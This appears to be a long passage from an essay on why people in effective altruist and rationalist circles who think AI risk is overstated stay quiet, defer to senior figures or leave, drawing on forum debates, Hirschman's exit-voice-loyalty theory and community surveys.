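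If her post gets through, readers vote on it. The moderator who designed the rate limits doubted that many people lost points simply for disagreeing with the site's consensus. He thought most of those who complained had argued poorly or repeated old arguments without answering the usual rebuttals.

| | Weak post | Strong post |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the consensus | Somewhat upvoted | Upvoted |
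| Disagrees with the consensus | Somewhat downvoted, or heavily if rude | Heavily upvoted |

LessWrong users have sometimes welcomed strong dissent. For a long time the site's most upvoted post was a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute by Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy. Paul Christiano's list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky was also highly upvoted.

Even if the table is accurate, inexperienced sceptics are at a disadvantage. Most people's early posts are mediocre. A mediocre post that repeats the consensus earns a few points and some encouragement, while someone who writes one that challenges it may lose points and eventually the right to reply. Alarmed newcomers therefore get more practice than sceptical ones.

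One EA Forum user, who thinks human-level AI is unlikely to arrive soon, argued that people who try to downvote bad reasoning on disputed subjects will mostly end up downvoting conclusions they dislike. The user reported losing points for giving standard definitions of machine learning terms and for pointing out an error that the Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged. By the user's account, long conversations went much better, and three of about five people who argued with the user at length over two months changed their minds in some significant way.

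No published analysis seems to compare votes on sceptical and alarmed posts of similar quality. *EA Forum cards* comes closest. It used GPT-5.5 to rate up to ten posts by each of the forum's 30 highest-scoring authors on 41 scales, including one from dismissive of AI risk to very alarmed, but it did not relate these ratings to votes. It also gave the model each post's score, which could have influenced the ratings of quality, and a sample of successful authors leaves out anyone who gave up after a bad reception. *From Paperclips to Bombs* classified LessWrong posts by whether they treated AI risk as tangible or abstract, but its aim was to track how common each approach was before and after ChatGPT's release.

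Individual scores vary a lot, even for one critic. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) expected a financial crash that would make effective altruists reconsider their views. That post scored 39. In 2026, Bouchard's post on "sloppy research" behind fears of superhuman AI scored 14, and one comparing "EA 1.0" and "EA 2.0" scored −7. A post on LessWrong offered to bet against people who expected powerful AI soon. According to one commenter, it got more than three times the karma of anything else published that day. These examples show that sceptics can do well, but not whether alarmed posts of the same quality do better.

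### Who is uncomfortable criticising whom

Votes also don't reflect the criticism people decide not to post. Ozzie Gooen runs QURI, a group that works on evaluating projects meant to improve the long-term future. Writing about unposted criticism on the EA Forum in 2023, he suggested as a first approximation that "Everyone is at least a little of afraid of everyone else".

Gooen thought people felt freest to criticise global health charities. The founders of GiveWell, which recommends such charities, were not friends with the people they assessed. Organisations concerned with the long-term future got much less public evaluation, partly because the likely evaluators went to the same conferences as the people they would judge. He made a partial exception for AI safety, where people argued candidly about strategies and research directions. They were most nervous about criticising funders and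 senior figures.

Leaders were uncomfortable too. They were heavily outnumbered and looked like bullies if they answered a critic in public, but they could still act against the critic in private. Gooen called this combination "catastrophic for trust building". He thought even a 3% chance of lasting resentment might deter an employee from criticising a manager who seemed perfectly nice.

Gooen's most important claim was that the people who could give the best criticism generally stay quiet. The loudest critics tend to have little to lose, often because they are new to the community or on its edge, so they also know less about it. Gooen knew several people who had given him interesting objections in person but were reluctant to post them. If he is right, readers see an unrepresentative sample of criticism and may conclude that the case against the usual views is weaker than it is. They may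 also get tired of reading poor objections and miss a good one.

Gooen relied on anecdotes, introspection and management books, and he called his own Twitter polls very biased. The first replies to his post were also personal testimony, and they reached different conclusions. One commenter, a philosopher who had often criticised parts of effective altruism and found doing so stressful, said he spoke to many people who did not find longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority, very plausible. They had decided, rationally in his opinion, that it was not smart to say anything. He suggested that leaders might miss this because colleagues who mostly agree with a funder feel safe raising small objections, so the funder concludes that everyone feels safe.

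The critic who writes the blog *Ineffective Altruism* had a much happier experience. Effective altruists often read his criticisms to the end, preferred the more rigorous ones and regularly invited him to speak. He found them more open to critics than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones. But he had sometimes been frightened and could not rule out being penalised. He also did not claim to speak for critics in other positions.

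Both accounts could easily be true, because a critic with a blog and an audience learns how people treat well-known critics, while the philosopher was describing people who had never published their doubts. Neither was asked about AI risk estimates in particular, and someone can reject longtermism and still think AI is likely to kill everyone within ten years.

### Being ignored

Another commenter told Gooen that the AI safety field barely engaged with criticism, even when it was well written, and that this was a bigger problem than discomfort. His example was a series of posts by a machine learning researcher questioning deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI system might pretend to share its developers' goals during training. By his count, one of the posts had received at most two comments that engaged with the argument. Gooen agreed that there were other obstacles. He added that critics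 can easily waste a lot of time writing to decision-makers because they misjudge how decision-makers think.

Being ignored can silence people as effectively as hostility. In the earlier invented example, the value of speaking fell from 3 to −1 when a researcher's chance of success dropped from 5% to 1%, which could happen because hardly anyone read her post. Hostile replies would have the same effect if they raised her expected losses from 2 to 6. She stays silent in both cases, but kinder comments would help only against hostility. If nobody reads the post, she mostly loses the time it takes to write, which politeness does not reduce.

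Will Howard made a similar point in *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?*, a discussion from 2024. He expected most people to suggest ways to make the forum less unpleasant, and thought they should also consider how to make posting more rewarding. Readers can't tell from a score alone which of these problems an author has. Bouchard's post with −7 points drew 20 comments, while the one with 14 points drew eight. An author who wants to change minds might prefer the first result if some of the comments are serious.

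### Domesticated dissenters

Some critics get a regular hearing and still have little effect. Thomson (1968) described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, drawing on his five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. Officials who doubted the war spoke up, and their colleagues made them feel at home. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate. His colleagues periodically asked him to make his case. Afterward, he presumably felt he had fought for what was right, they felt they had listened, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

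Thomson called giving critics a recognized role as dissenters the "domestication of dissenters". Hirschman borrowed the idea in his 1970 book and explained that the role weakens whoever accepts it, because once colleagues know what a dissenter will say, they can discount it in advance.

An objection is weaker evidence of a flaw when the critic objects to almost every paper. Suppose, with invented figures, that readers think an alarming paper has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. A famous sceptic attacks every flawed paper and 95% of sound ones, so his attack raises that chance only to 31%. A colleague who rarely objects attacks 60% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones, so her objection raises it to 72%. Readers who consider only who objected are right to ignore the sceptic, but unless they read his argument, they will miss any real mistake he has found.

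Some people in the AI debate, including well-known participants, have had their views attributed to the kind of person they are. One LessWrong commenter began a summary of the economist Robin Hanson's position with "Robin Hanson is weird". Yudkowsky said that people who accept his arguments but give lower estimates "enact the ritual of the young optimistic scientist", according to *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*. The LessWrong commenter also made a substantive complaint, that Hanson describes a future without humane values and accepts it. If so, part of the gap between Hanson and the pessimists comes from what they count as doom, and readers would be right to adjust for that.

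Other cases don't fit this pattern well. Readers rewarded Karnofsky's critique, and Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky in public and later became one of the field's most prominent voices. Christiano's recent warnings may carry more weight because he used to be known as the less gloomy of the two. By the same reasoning, predictability makes alarmed speakers less persuasive too, and Yudkowsky's next warning should persuade hardly anyone who has heard the earlier ones.

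*Ineffective Altruism* is closer to Ball's case, since the people it criticises invite its author to speak and listen politely. Whether he has been domesticated depends on whether any of them later changed a grant, a project or an estimate, and nobody seems to have recorded that. Ball also sat in the room where officials made the decisions, whereas most forum critics have no such position to lose and usually struggle to be heard at all.

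Thomson's other idea, the "effectiveness trap", probably applies more widely. Officials, even famous men near the end of their careers, stayed quiet on one issue to keep their influence on the next. A safety researcher at an AI company might likewise keep an unusual estimate to herself until an important decision, but she can always tell herself that the next one will matter more. Thomson accepted that staying might do some good, and that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

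### Faster than peer review

If an academic journal or conference sends a dissenter's paper out for review, a few people have to read it and reply, which nobody on a forum has to do. But AI safety researchers often skip this process. Transformer reports that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

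The best argument for a forum is speed. LessWrong can produce a detailed, good-faith discussion within days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that a leading conference has condemned the practice.

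How much a three-month wait for reviewers matters depends on how soon one expects AI to become dangerous, which is itself in dispute. The wait would take up about 8% of the remaining time for someone who expects an AI takeover within three years, but under 1% for someone who thinks the danger is 30 years away. Alarmed researchers therefore have more reason to publish on forums and sceptical ones to publish in journals, which makes it easier for each group to overlook the other's best work.

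Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, found signs of this separation. Language researchers complained that newcomers from AI safety kept reinventing existing methods because they did not engage with mainstream conferences. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They worried that a small, close-knit set of authors who already expected rogue AI would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk seriously.

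Peer review would not treat every dissenter fairly either. Krueger said that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", so a reviewer in 2015 might have rejected a paper arguing that AI risk is high as readily as a LessWrong reader today might downvote one arguing that it is low. Reviewers are also better at checking an experiment than at judging whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 30%. For experimental work, though, researchers mostly do not have to choose between speed and review. Machine learning researchers routinely post a paper online before submitting it to a conference, which takes extra work but does not delay readers.

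## Deference to senior figures

Few readers of a forum post or conference paper can judge for themselves whether the risk of extinction is closer to 1% or 30%, so many adopt the estimate of someone they respect. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguishes this from deferring to authority, which means going along with a view because an organisation expects it or because it is customary. A junior researcher may have to run the experiment her manager wants, but she may also come to share her manager's p(doom) without being required to.

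### When borrowing an estimate makes sense

People can reasonably borrow an estimate from someone who has seen more evidence when they have no practical way to check it. A policy analyst with a briefing due on Friday doesn't have time to study how neural networks learn, and an estimate from someone who has studied this for ten years will probably be better than her own guess.

Effective altruists also had good early experiences of deferring. Joey (2022) pointed out in *Deference Culture in EA* that many of them started by following GiveWell, whose full-time staff evaluate charities better than a typical donor could. Joey often met highly involved members who also deferred on their choice of cause and career. A donor who doubts GiveWell can look up the trials behind a recommendation, but there are no trials of human extinction, so anyone who adopts another person's risk estimate is trusting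 that person's judgement as well as their knowledge.

Deference mostly harms whoever listens next. If ten people repeat one person's estimate, a newcomer who talks to all eleven hears only one independent opinion. In an invented example, suppose she initially puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks she is 1.5 times as likely to meet an alarmed expert if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. One alarmed expert should raise her estimate to about 14%, and eleven independent ones to about 91%. If she doesn't know that ten of them are repeating the eleventh, she ends up at 91% on evidence that supports 14%. Psychologists such as Richardson (2025) call this an information cascade.

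In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke worried that people were treating one another's predictions of when very powerful AI will arrive as independent, when all of them came from perhaps ten people. In 2018, one commenter had tried to find the source of a prediction that AI would soon reach a certain milestone. More than a dozen people had repeated it because smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter traced it to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was right about the milestone, which came about a year later, but almost nobody who had repeated his prediction could explain it.

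Another commenter described an opposite habit, "anti-deference", in which people reject a view because of who holds it. When Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of deep learning, says that current methods can't lead to human-level AI, people who don't take him seriously may become more confident that it is near. Both habits could hurt a researcher with a low risk estimate, if her colleagues borrow higher estimates from people they admire and discount hers because it sounds like something Marcus would say.

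### Whom forum users followed in 2022

For *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong in October 2022, asking whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher known for a long report on timelines. Each of these answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Respondents next most often named Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting powerful AI soon. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order slightly but left the same people at the top.

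Even this short list overstates the variety of views. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, and named the group after Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy grantee who took her timelines from this group may therefore have agreed with her funder without feeling any pressure to do so.

The answers are four years old, and they concern timelines rather than risk. Someone could accept Cotra's dates and still think AI will be harmless when it arrives. Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, so the respondents probably don't represent forum users, let alone the whole field. Clarke was surprised by how many people said they relied on their own view, and wondered whether they said so partly because it is cool to have one. A commenter suggested that the survey had really measured whom people claim to defer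 to.

Later testimony suggests that this deference continued. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), the alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote that most work on reducing extinction risk assumed that human-level AI was less than a decade away, and that this consensus was partly unreal. He wanted people who couldn't defend the prediction in a debate to say they had taken it from someone else, so that he could argue with that person. The prediction might still be correct.

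He also gave an example from his own career. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, he gave them a technical justification. He now wishes he had first told them that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did. He still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on AI risk, but he thinks such deference did damage by leading the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI.

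### Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky's record

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction from AI as virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, put the risk this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He was already known for criticising the classic arguments for AI risk in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). He noticed that the essay alarmed people although it contained no substantial new arguments, and took this as a sign that they were deferring to Yudkowsky.

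Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel pointed out that in 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably by 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could improve itself without much computing power. Garfinkel thought the enormous amounts of computing power and data behind recent progress counted against that scenario. He also argued that Yudkowsky's early case for AI risk had such large gaps that it did not justify the roughly 50% chance of doom Yudkowsky remembered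 believing in at the time.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask people to defer to him. The first two predictions were plainly wrong and, like the current one, were confident forecasts of doom or transformation from a new technology. But a list of his worst predictions can't show that Yudkowsky is less reliable than his colleagues, because nobody has made the same list for them.

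Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, replied that a mixed track record is "the price of entry" in a new field, and that people with cleaner records had mostly made no big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been unusually good at finding such ideas. He added that comparing records favours people who have already adjusted their estimates towards everyone else's. They look well calibrated, but they may be deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

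Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, answered that numbers matter to anyone who has to make decisions now. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put doom from AI at 99.99%. At that probability, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't kill everyone first, so a funder should value that work at a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth. At 50%, the work keeps half its value. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, at which the work would still keep only a twentieth of its value.

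Ngo thought funders should divide their resources among several worldviews and let each guide decisions on the questions most important to it. Yudkowsky's exact level of confidence would then matter much less. Shah agreed this was reasonable but pointed out that cutting one adviser's weight from 50% to 30% would still redirect a fifth of the money. Ngo's argument is stronger for a researcher choosing what to read, and Shah's is stronger for a funder or for a member of the public who wants to know how worried to be.

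Some commenters defended Yudkowsky's estimates. One wrote that he had probably been underconfident, since many alignment researchers now put the probability of doom above 50%. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached their estimates independently, but some may have been deferring to Yudkowsky.

### What the criticism cost

Garfinkel's post, published under the username bmg, received a score of 291 and 194 comments, so the field did not ignore him. Ngo downvoted it and told people to read Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky instead, adding that the agreements reflected well on Yudkowsky's record. Garfinkel agreed that Christiano's list was more useful overall. Other readers complained that the post's title misleadingly suggested a balanced assessment. One was a little confused that the forum's rules allowed the post, and another replied that banning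 it would have been worse.

He then wrote a long reply to his critics, conceding that he had not properly supported his main conclusion and should have explained how he chose his examples. He still held that pioneers aren't always the best judges of their own ideas. For instance, the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously may not be the most reliable judge of whether it is true.

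So the visible costs were time and some blunt criticism. The discussion doesn't reveal whether any colleague or funder thought less of him afterwards.

Garfinkel's standing probably helped. He admitted in the post that he hadn't properly read some of the papers he was criticising, and people still argued with him at length. A newcomer who admitted the same would probably have been told to read them first. When someone disagrees with a famous expert, readers have to decide whether the critic has found a mistake or missed the point. Garfinkel's earlier work made it less likely that he had missed the point. Readers will more readily assume this of an unknown critic, and they are often right, but the assumption puts unknown critics who have found a mistake at a disadvantage.

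Senior figures can disagree more safely, but people may still defer to someone else. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, told Benson-Tilsen that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time, and that he had written posts and comments about them then. The two argued over what Benson-Tilsen had meant, and Benson-Tilsen banned Dai from commenting on his posts, though he later withdrew his harshest reason for the ban. Losing access to one author's comment sections is a small penalty for someone with Dai's reputation.

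A commenter on *11 ways to be less deferential* found it easier to speak when nobody present looked up to them, because nobody would then accept a mistaken idea out of deference. This might reassure junior researchers who are afraid of misleading others, but it won't help those who are afraid of looking stupid.

### A data scientist who could not decide

Some people never disagree because they never form an opinion. In 2022 a Finnish data scientist with a master's degree in computer science, who helped organise the country's effective altruism group, described years of failing to form an opinion on AI safety. At first she told people she didn't know enough, and later that she wasn't talented enough to work on it. By 2021 she had several years' experience building machine learning systems and could no longer believe either excuse.

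She read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that had persuaded many people to worry about AI risk, and took the risk less seriously afterwards. She then joined an introductory course, where she found herself playing a part, using the right jargon and talking about what "we" should do. After each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. The act let her take part in discussions but kept her from examining her doubts. An observer would have thought she shared the field's concern.

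People also deferred to her. One acquaintance had become less worried about AI because she worked in the field and didn't seem to think it was important. The acquaintance had treated her scepticism as an expert's judgement, though she had voiced it only hesitantly and still had no settled opinion.

When she finally published her doubts, the response was kind. Ngo, who had designed the course, guessed that she was unconvinced largely because her standards of reasoning were unusually high. He also rewrote a passage in the course materials after she objected that it described a system as deceiving people when they had only misjudged its behaviour. Her account is one person's experience, and she had met few professional safety researchers. But it suggests that junior dissenters may overestimate the personal risks of voice, and that they can't find this out without speaking up.

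### Reporting an independent impression

One popular remedy is to state two estimates. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you ignored the fact that other people disagree with you. It can reflect their reasons, as far as you know them. Your all-things-considered belief also reflects who believes what and how much you trust them. Aird recommends basing decisions on the all-things-considered belief, while feeling free to report the independent impression and saying which of the two you are giving. According to the forum's entry on *independent impression*, others had drawn the same distinction earlier, including Gregory Lewis, who wrote of "credence by my lights".

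Suppose a researcher estimates the risk at 2% from her own reasoning, but settles on 10% because she respects colleagues who say 20%. If she reports only the 10%, she hides most of her disagreement, and listeners count her colleagues' opinion a second time. Reporting both figures tells them what she concluded on her own. She may also find it easier to speak up, because she can say 2% without claiming to know better than everyone else.

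The objection to separating deference from persuasion is that people can't keep the two apart. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post warned that they "bleed into each other over time". When an admired colleague gives technical reasons for expecting AI soon, a listener may think the reasons persuaded her when she has just trusted the colleague. The colleague may also have left out the best counterarguments. Clarke replied that being persuaded by an argument doesn't count as deference, but he later listed the vague boundary between the two as a limitation of his survey.

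The objection weakens the advice but doesn't defeat it. A researcher who can't say how much of her 10% estimate is her own can usually say whose work she has read and whether she could defend its assumptions. Clarke suggested this, and *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) also recommends naming one's sources. If ten people name the same source, a listener can work out that she has only one opinion to assess.

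Which estimate a dissenter acts on also affects whether she leaves. At 10%, the researcher in the example has good reason to stay in AI safety, while at 2% she might move to another cause. Some forum users think people should follow their independent impressions when choosing careers, because the community would then spread its efforts across the full range of its members' views. Others reply that nobody has time to form a well-informed impression of every question relevant to a career. If the researcher follows Aird's advice, she stays because she trusts the people who disagree with her, even though her own impression is that the field's usual estimate is ten times too high.

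## How effective altruist and rationalist identity delays leaving

Friendships can also keep a researcher in a field when she thinks its usual risk estimate is far too high. Hirschman thought this kind of loyalty helped organisations more than economists usually admitted.

### Why delay can be useful

Loyalty helps reform because a dissatisfied member can leave in an afternoon, while persuading an organisation to change can take years. Suppose a campaign for reform takes a year. A member with no attachment gives up after three months, and the campaign fails. If loyalty keeps her for another twelve months, she is still a member when the leaders give way, but if it would keep her for forty years, they can safely ignore her. Hirschman compared loyalty to a tariff that protects a struggling industry. The tariff gives the industry time to improve, but an industry protected from all imports has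 no reason to.

Hirschman thought a loyalist stays because she expects that she or somebody else will put things right. He distinguished this from blind faith, such as Abraham's readiness to sacrifice Isaac because God had told him to. A loyalist is also the member most likely to threaten to resign, since she will try everything else before resigning.

Hirschman concluded that loyalty does the most good where it seems least reasonable. Two football clubs in one city may be nearly interchangeable, so a single bad season could empty a stadium if supporters weren't loyal. An engineer at an AI safety non-profit is in much the same position if he could do similar work at an AI company next month. Loyalty is less necessary for keeping a theorist who would have to start his career again if he left.

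Organisations can also create loyalty by making it hard to join or painful to leave. Hirschman thought this could suppress both exit and voice. In a gang or a totalitarian party, where leaving counts as treason, members can hardly use the threat of leaving as leverage. Loyalty may also keep people quiet after they leave. Adelman gives the example of General James Mattis, who resigned as Donald Trump's defence secretary in late 2018 after profound disagreements but did not criticise the president publicly until June 2020. Many other establishment figures then followed his lead.

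### People who paid a lot to join

In 1959 two psychologists invited college women to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder material, and the rest read nothing. They then listened to what they thought was the group's latest discussion, but it was a recording the psychologists had made as dull as they could. The women given the most embarrassing reading liked the discussion most. The psychologists thought this was because people hate to admit they have suffered for nothing, so they persuade themselves that the group is worth it.

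Hirschman thought this explained only how such members behave at first. Someone who gave up a lot to join will overlook an organisation's decline for longer than other members, but the decline may become too obvious to deny. She can still make her sacrifice worthwhile by getting the group to improve, so he expected her to protest harder than members who had joined easily. In an appendix to the book, he and the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder proposed an experiment in which people would go through initiations of different severity, to see who did most to change a group that disappointed them.

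They do not seem to have published any results. The career summary on Zimbardo's website, *Philip G. Zimbardo*, lists no such study among his publications up to 1976. The only paper it lists with Snyder in that period, from 1970, is about how distraction changes the effect of a persuasive message. Zimbardo could have run the experiment without publishing it, but by the summer of 1971 he was busy with the Stanford prison experiment. Hirschman's prediction of harder protest therefore still rests mostly on reasoning.

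Some people make large sacrifices to enter AI safety, even though the field has no hazing. They abandon a PhD, move to Berkeley, or pledge a tenth of their income to charity. If Hirschman was right, someone who did this because she put the risk at 20% will be slow to notice evidence that it is 2%, but once she notices, she will complain more loudly than a colleague who answered a job advertisement. The 1959 experiment only weakly supports this prediction, because its participants endured a few minutes of embarrassment, which is not much like committing to a career.

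### Living with one's colleagues

Effective altruists and rationalists can share far more than work. One forum post about leaving listed group houses, co-working spaces, student groups, conferences with afterparties and a team that looks after the community's health. A merchant who was fed up with the Nigerian railways could stop using them without changing where he lived.

Such ties increase a researcher's loyalty, L in the earlier decision rule, but they also increase v, her cost of voice, because disagreeing would annoy her friends. If the invented researcher moves into a group house and starts dating a colleague, L might rise from 10 to 25 and v from 2 to 8. She would then neither speak nor leave, though before the move she had good reason to do both. Hirschman expected loyalty to make people speak up instead of leaving, but close friendships can keep them from doing either. She may still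 tell her partner what she thinks, but people who read the field's published estimates won't learn that she disagrees.

A lease is a different kind of tie from a belief in the cause. A review by Dowding and colleagues (2000), also called *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, found the research on Hirschman's theory somewhat disappointing for such a perceptive idea. They argued that researchers had to separate the foundations of loyalty before they could test the theory. In AI safety, people can be loyal to an employer, to the community, or to the goal of preventing catastrophe, and these loyalties lead to different behaviour when an estimate changes.

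Suppose a researcher's estimate of AI risk falls from 20% to 1%. If she is loyal mainly to her employer, she keeps her job and perhaps moves to a project that still seems useful, such as making models harder to hack. If she is loyal mainly to effective altruism, she would look for another cause within the movement, which also works on malaria and pandemics, so she could change her work and keep her friends.

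If someone working on AI risk is loyal to the goal, she has to work out where she can do the most good. Suppose her career would remove a millionth of whatever risk there is. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 1,600 expected lives if she puts the risk at 20% and 80 if she puts it at 1%. If she could save 400 by working on pandemics instead, she should stay at the higher estimate and leave at the lower one. She should also tell her colleagues why, since they may be in the same position.

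If a researcher at an AI company raises her risk estimate from 20% to 80%, loyalty to her employer is still a reason to stay, but loyalty to the goal may become a reason to resign.

### Surveys of the people who stayed

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 tested effective altruists' loyalty. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, *Updates on community health survey results*, found that 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it already had in response to the collapse, while 26% disagreed. Forty-one percent thought the movement had a leadership vacuum. Average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, compared with 7.16 in the regular EA Survey for 2022. Satisfaction recovered to 7.11 in the 2024 EA Survey, which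 2,078 people answered.

Members may have become happier, or the unhappy ones may have left. About 40% fewer people answered the survey in 2024 than in 2022, though that could have other causes, such as less publicity. In an invented example, 800 members rate their satisfaction at 7.75 and 200 rate it at 4, for an average of 7. If 150 of the unhappy members leave and everyone who remains becomes 0.3 points less satisfied, the average still rises to 7.2.

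Questions about staying also miss people who have already dropped out, as the survey's organisers pointed out. In 2024, 86% of respondents thought they were likely to be involved in three years' time, and under 5% thought it unlikely.

Among members who stayed, those who joined before 2010 had an average satisfaction of 6.25, against 7.55 for those who joined in 2024. Yet the survey found no striking difference between long-standing and newer members in how likely they thought they were to stay. If people left when they were unhappy, departures over 15 years should have made the remaining veterans the happiest group. Their staying looks a lot like loyalty, but few people joined that early, and they may be comparing today's movement with the smaller one they remember fondly.

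Answers about AI follow a similar pattern. Respondents who gave AI risk a higher priority tended to be more satisfied with the community, but they were about as likely as others to expect to stay. A member who comes to think the risk is overrated might become less satisfied and stay anyway. This is an inference from comparing different people, because the survey did not track how anyone's views changed. The survey also asked about priorities, not probability estimates, and someone who puts the risk at 2% could still give it top priority.

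Highly engaged members were more satisfied than others, as the theory of costly initiation predicts, though people also put more time into things they enjoy. Of the highly engaged members, 18% said that effective altruism had harmed their mental health, compared with 9% of less engaged members. Highly engaged members were also somewhat more likely to say it had helped.

### Stepping back

The post that listed the group houses was a dialogue between Alice, who is leaving effective altruism, and Bob, who wants her to stay. Alice still wants to do as much good as she can, and would happily work for some of the movement's organisations. But she gets upset when people criticise effective altruism on Twitter, and finds herself defending arguments she would otherwise reject. Bob warns her that she may do less good if she stops reading the forum and going to conferences. She admits she can't show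 he is wrong, but says she is comfortable with that.

The post's author said in the comments that they could not prove that leaving would do more good either, but thought people should resist moral blackmail. A community devoted to doing the most good can make its members feel that they have to show the world will be better if they leave, which nobody has to show when quitting a tennis club. That feeling makes leaving harder even if nobody pressures them to stay.

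Some readers recognised themselves in Alice. One had taken a year away without knowing whether they would come back, and thought it had been the right decision. Another felt much as she did but had decided to stay and push for change, fearing that the movement would get worse if all its disappointed members left. Hirschman would have called this reader a loyalist. Alice's complaints are about tribalism and deference to institutions, and she never mentions the probability of catastrophe. People who have cut their ties completely are also unlikely to comment on the forum.

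### Dropping the name

Others have stopped calling themselves effective altruists while continuing to work on AI safety. One effective altruist called this "a tidal wave" rather than a trend, but gave no count of people who had dropped the name. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the movement, now concentrates on AI, and some university groups have become AI safety groups. The same writer gave a fictionalised account of a retreat at which only three or four of about 25 guests were vegetarian or vegan, where they would once have expected about 70%.

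Some people probably avoid the effective altruist label to protect their reputations. One of the dialogue's readers said the label was easier to use when outsiders associated it with slightly odd, well-meaning charity enthusiasts than when they associated it with cryptocurrency and eugenics. When the EA Survey asked respondents in 2024 how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement, 53% answered above the midpoint. The rest were neutral or uncomfortable.

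For newcomers, the change probably makes disagreement easier. Someone who came to AI safety through a short course, and whose friends all work in other fields, can tell her colleagues that the risk is 1% without losing friends. By Hirschman's reasoning, she may also be less inclined to speak up, because she has little loyalty to keep her from leaving for a better offer.

It may do the opposite for people who have been around longer. An effective altruist who decides that AI risk is tiny can switch to malaria and still belong. Someone whose whole identity is AI safety has no other cause to switch to within the group, so if she changes her mind about the risk, she loses her reason for being a member. The writer who described the retreat worried that although effective altruists were supposed to welcome correction if they had misjudged AI, a group that recruits people directly into AI safety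 has less reason to keep asking whether it has.

A commenter suggested that an organisation could lose its most worried staff through gradual changes in culture. Hiring outsiders for their expertise and connections would shift the culture slightly, and the employees most concerned about extinction would dislike the change and leave, shifting it further. Nobody seems to have surveyed people who stopped calling themselves effective altruists or rationalists to find out whether they now disagree more openly or have become loyal to a smaller group.

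### When disagreeing is the loyal thing to do

Many effective altruists and rationalists would object that their communities admire people who change their minds, so a loyal member should speak up. Research on group identity gives this some support. Psychologists have argued that strongly attached members dissent for the sake of the group, and found that feeling personally harmed does not make them speak up more. A loyal researcher would then have a reason to speak up if she thought an exaggerated estimate was wasting the field's money, but she would probably put up with one that only embarrassed her in front of her parents.

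Some critics have been welcomed on the forums, which also supports the objection, but the objection probably applies best to moderate changes of mind. Rationalists admire a researcher who lowers her risk estimate from 20% to 8% after reading a careful paper, and her colleagues can congratulate her without reconsidering their jobs. If she lowers it to 0.1%, she is implying that many of them have chosen the wrong career, and she could reasonably expect a cooler reception, however good her reasons.

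A community's reputation for openness can also mislead its own members. If they believe that anyone who disagrees is free to say so, they will take silence for agreement, even when a colleague keeps quiet because she shares a house with them.

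## What a departure tells those who remain

When a researcher resigns, colleagues who took her silence for agreement may start to doubt that she agreed, though she may have left for other reasons. *The Great Wall of Silence*, Brito Vieira's study of dissent under authoritarian governments, describes silent exits as conveying little information, though they can force a response when many people leave at once. But AI safety groups usually lose one or two people at a time.

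### The odds that a leaver disagreed

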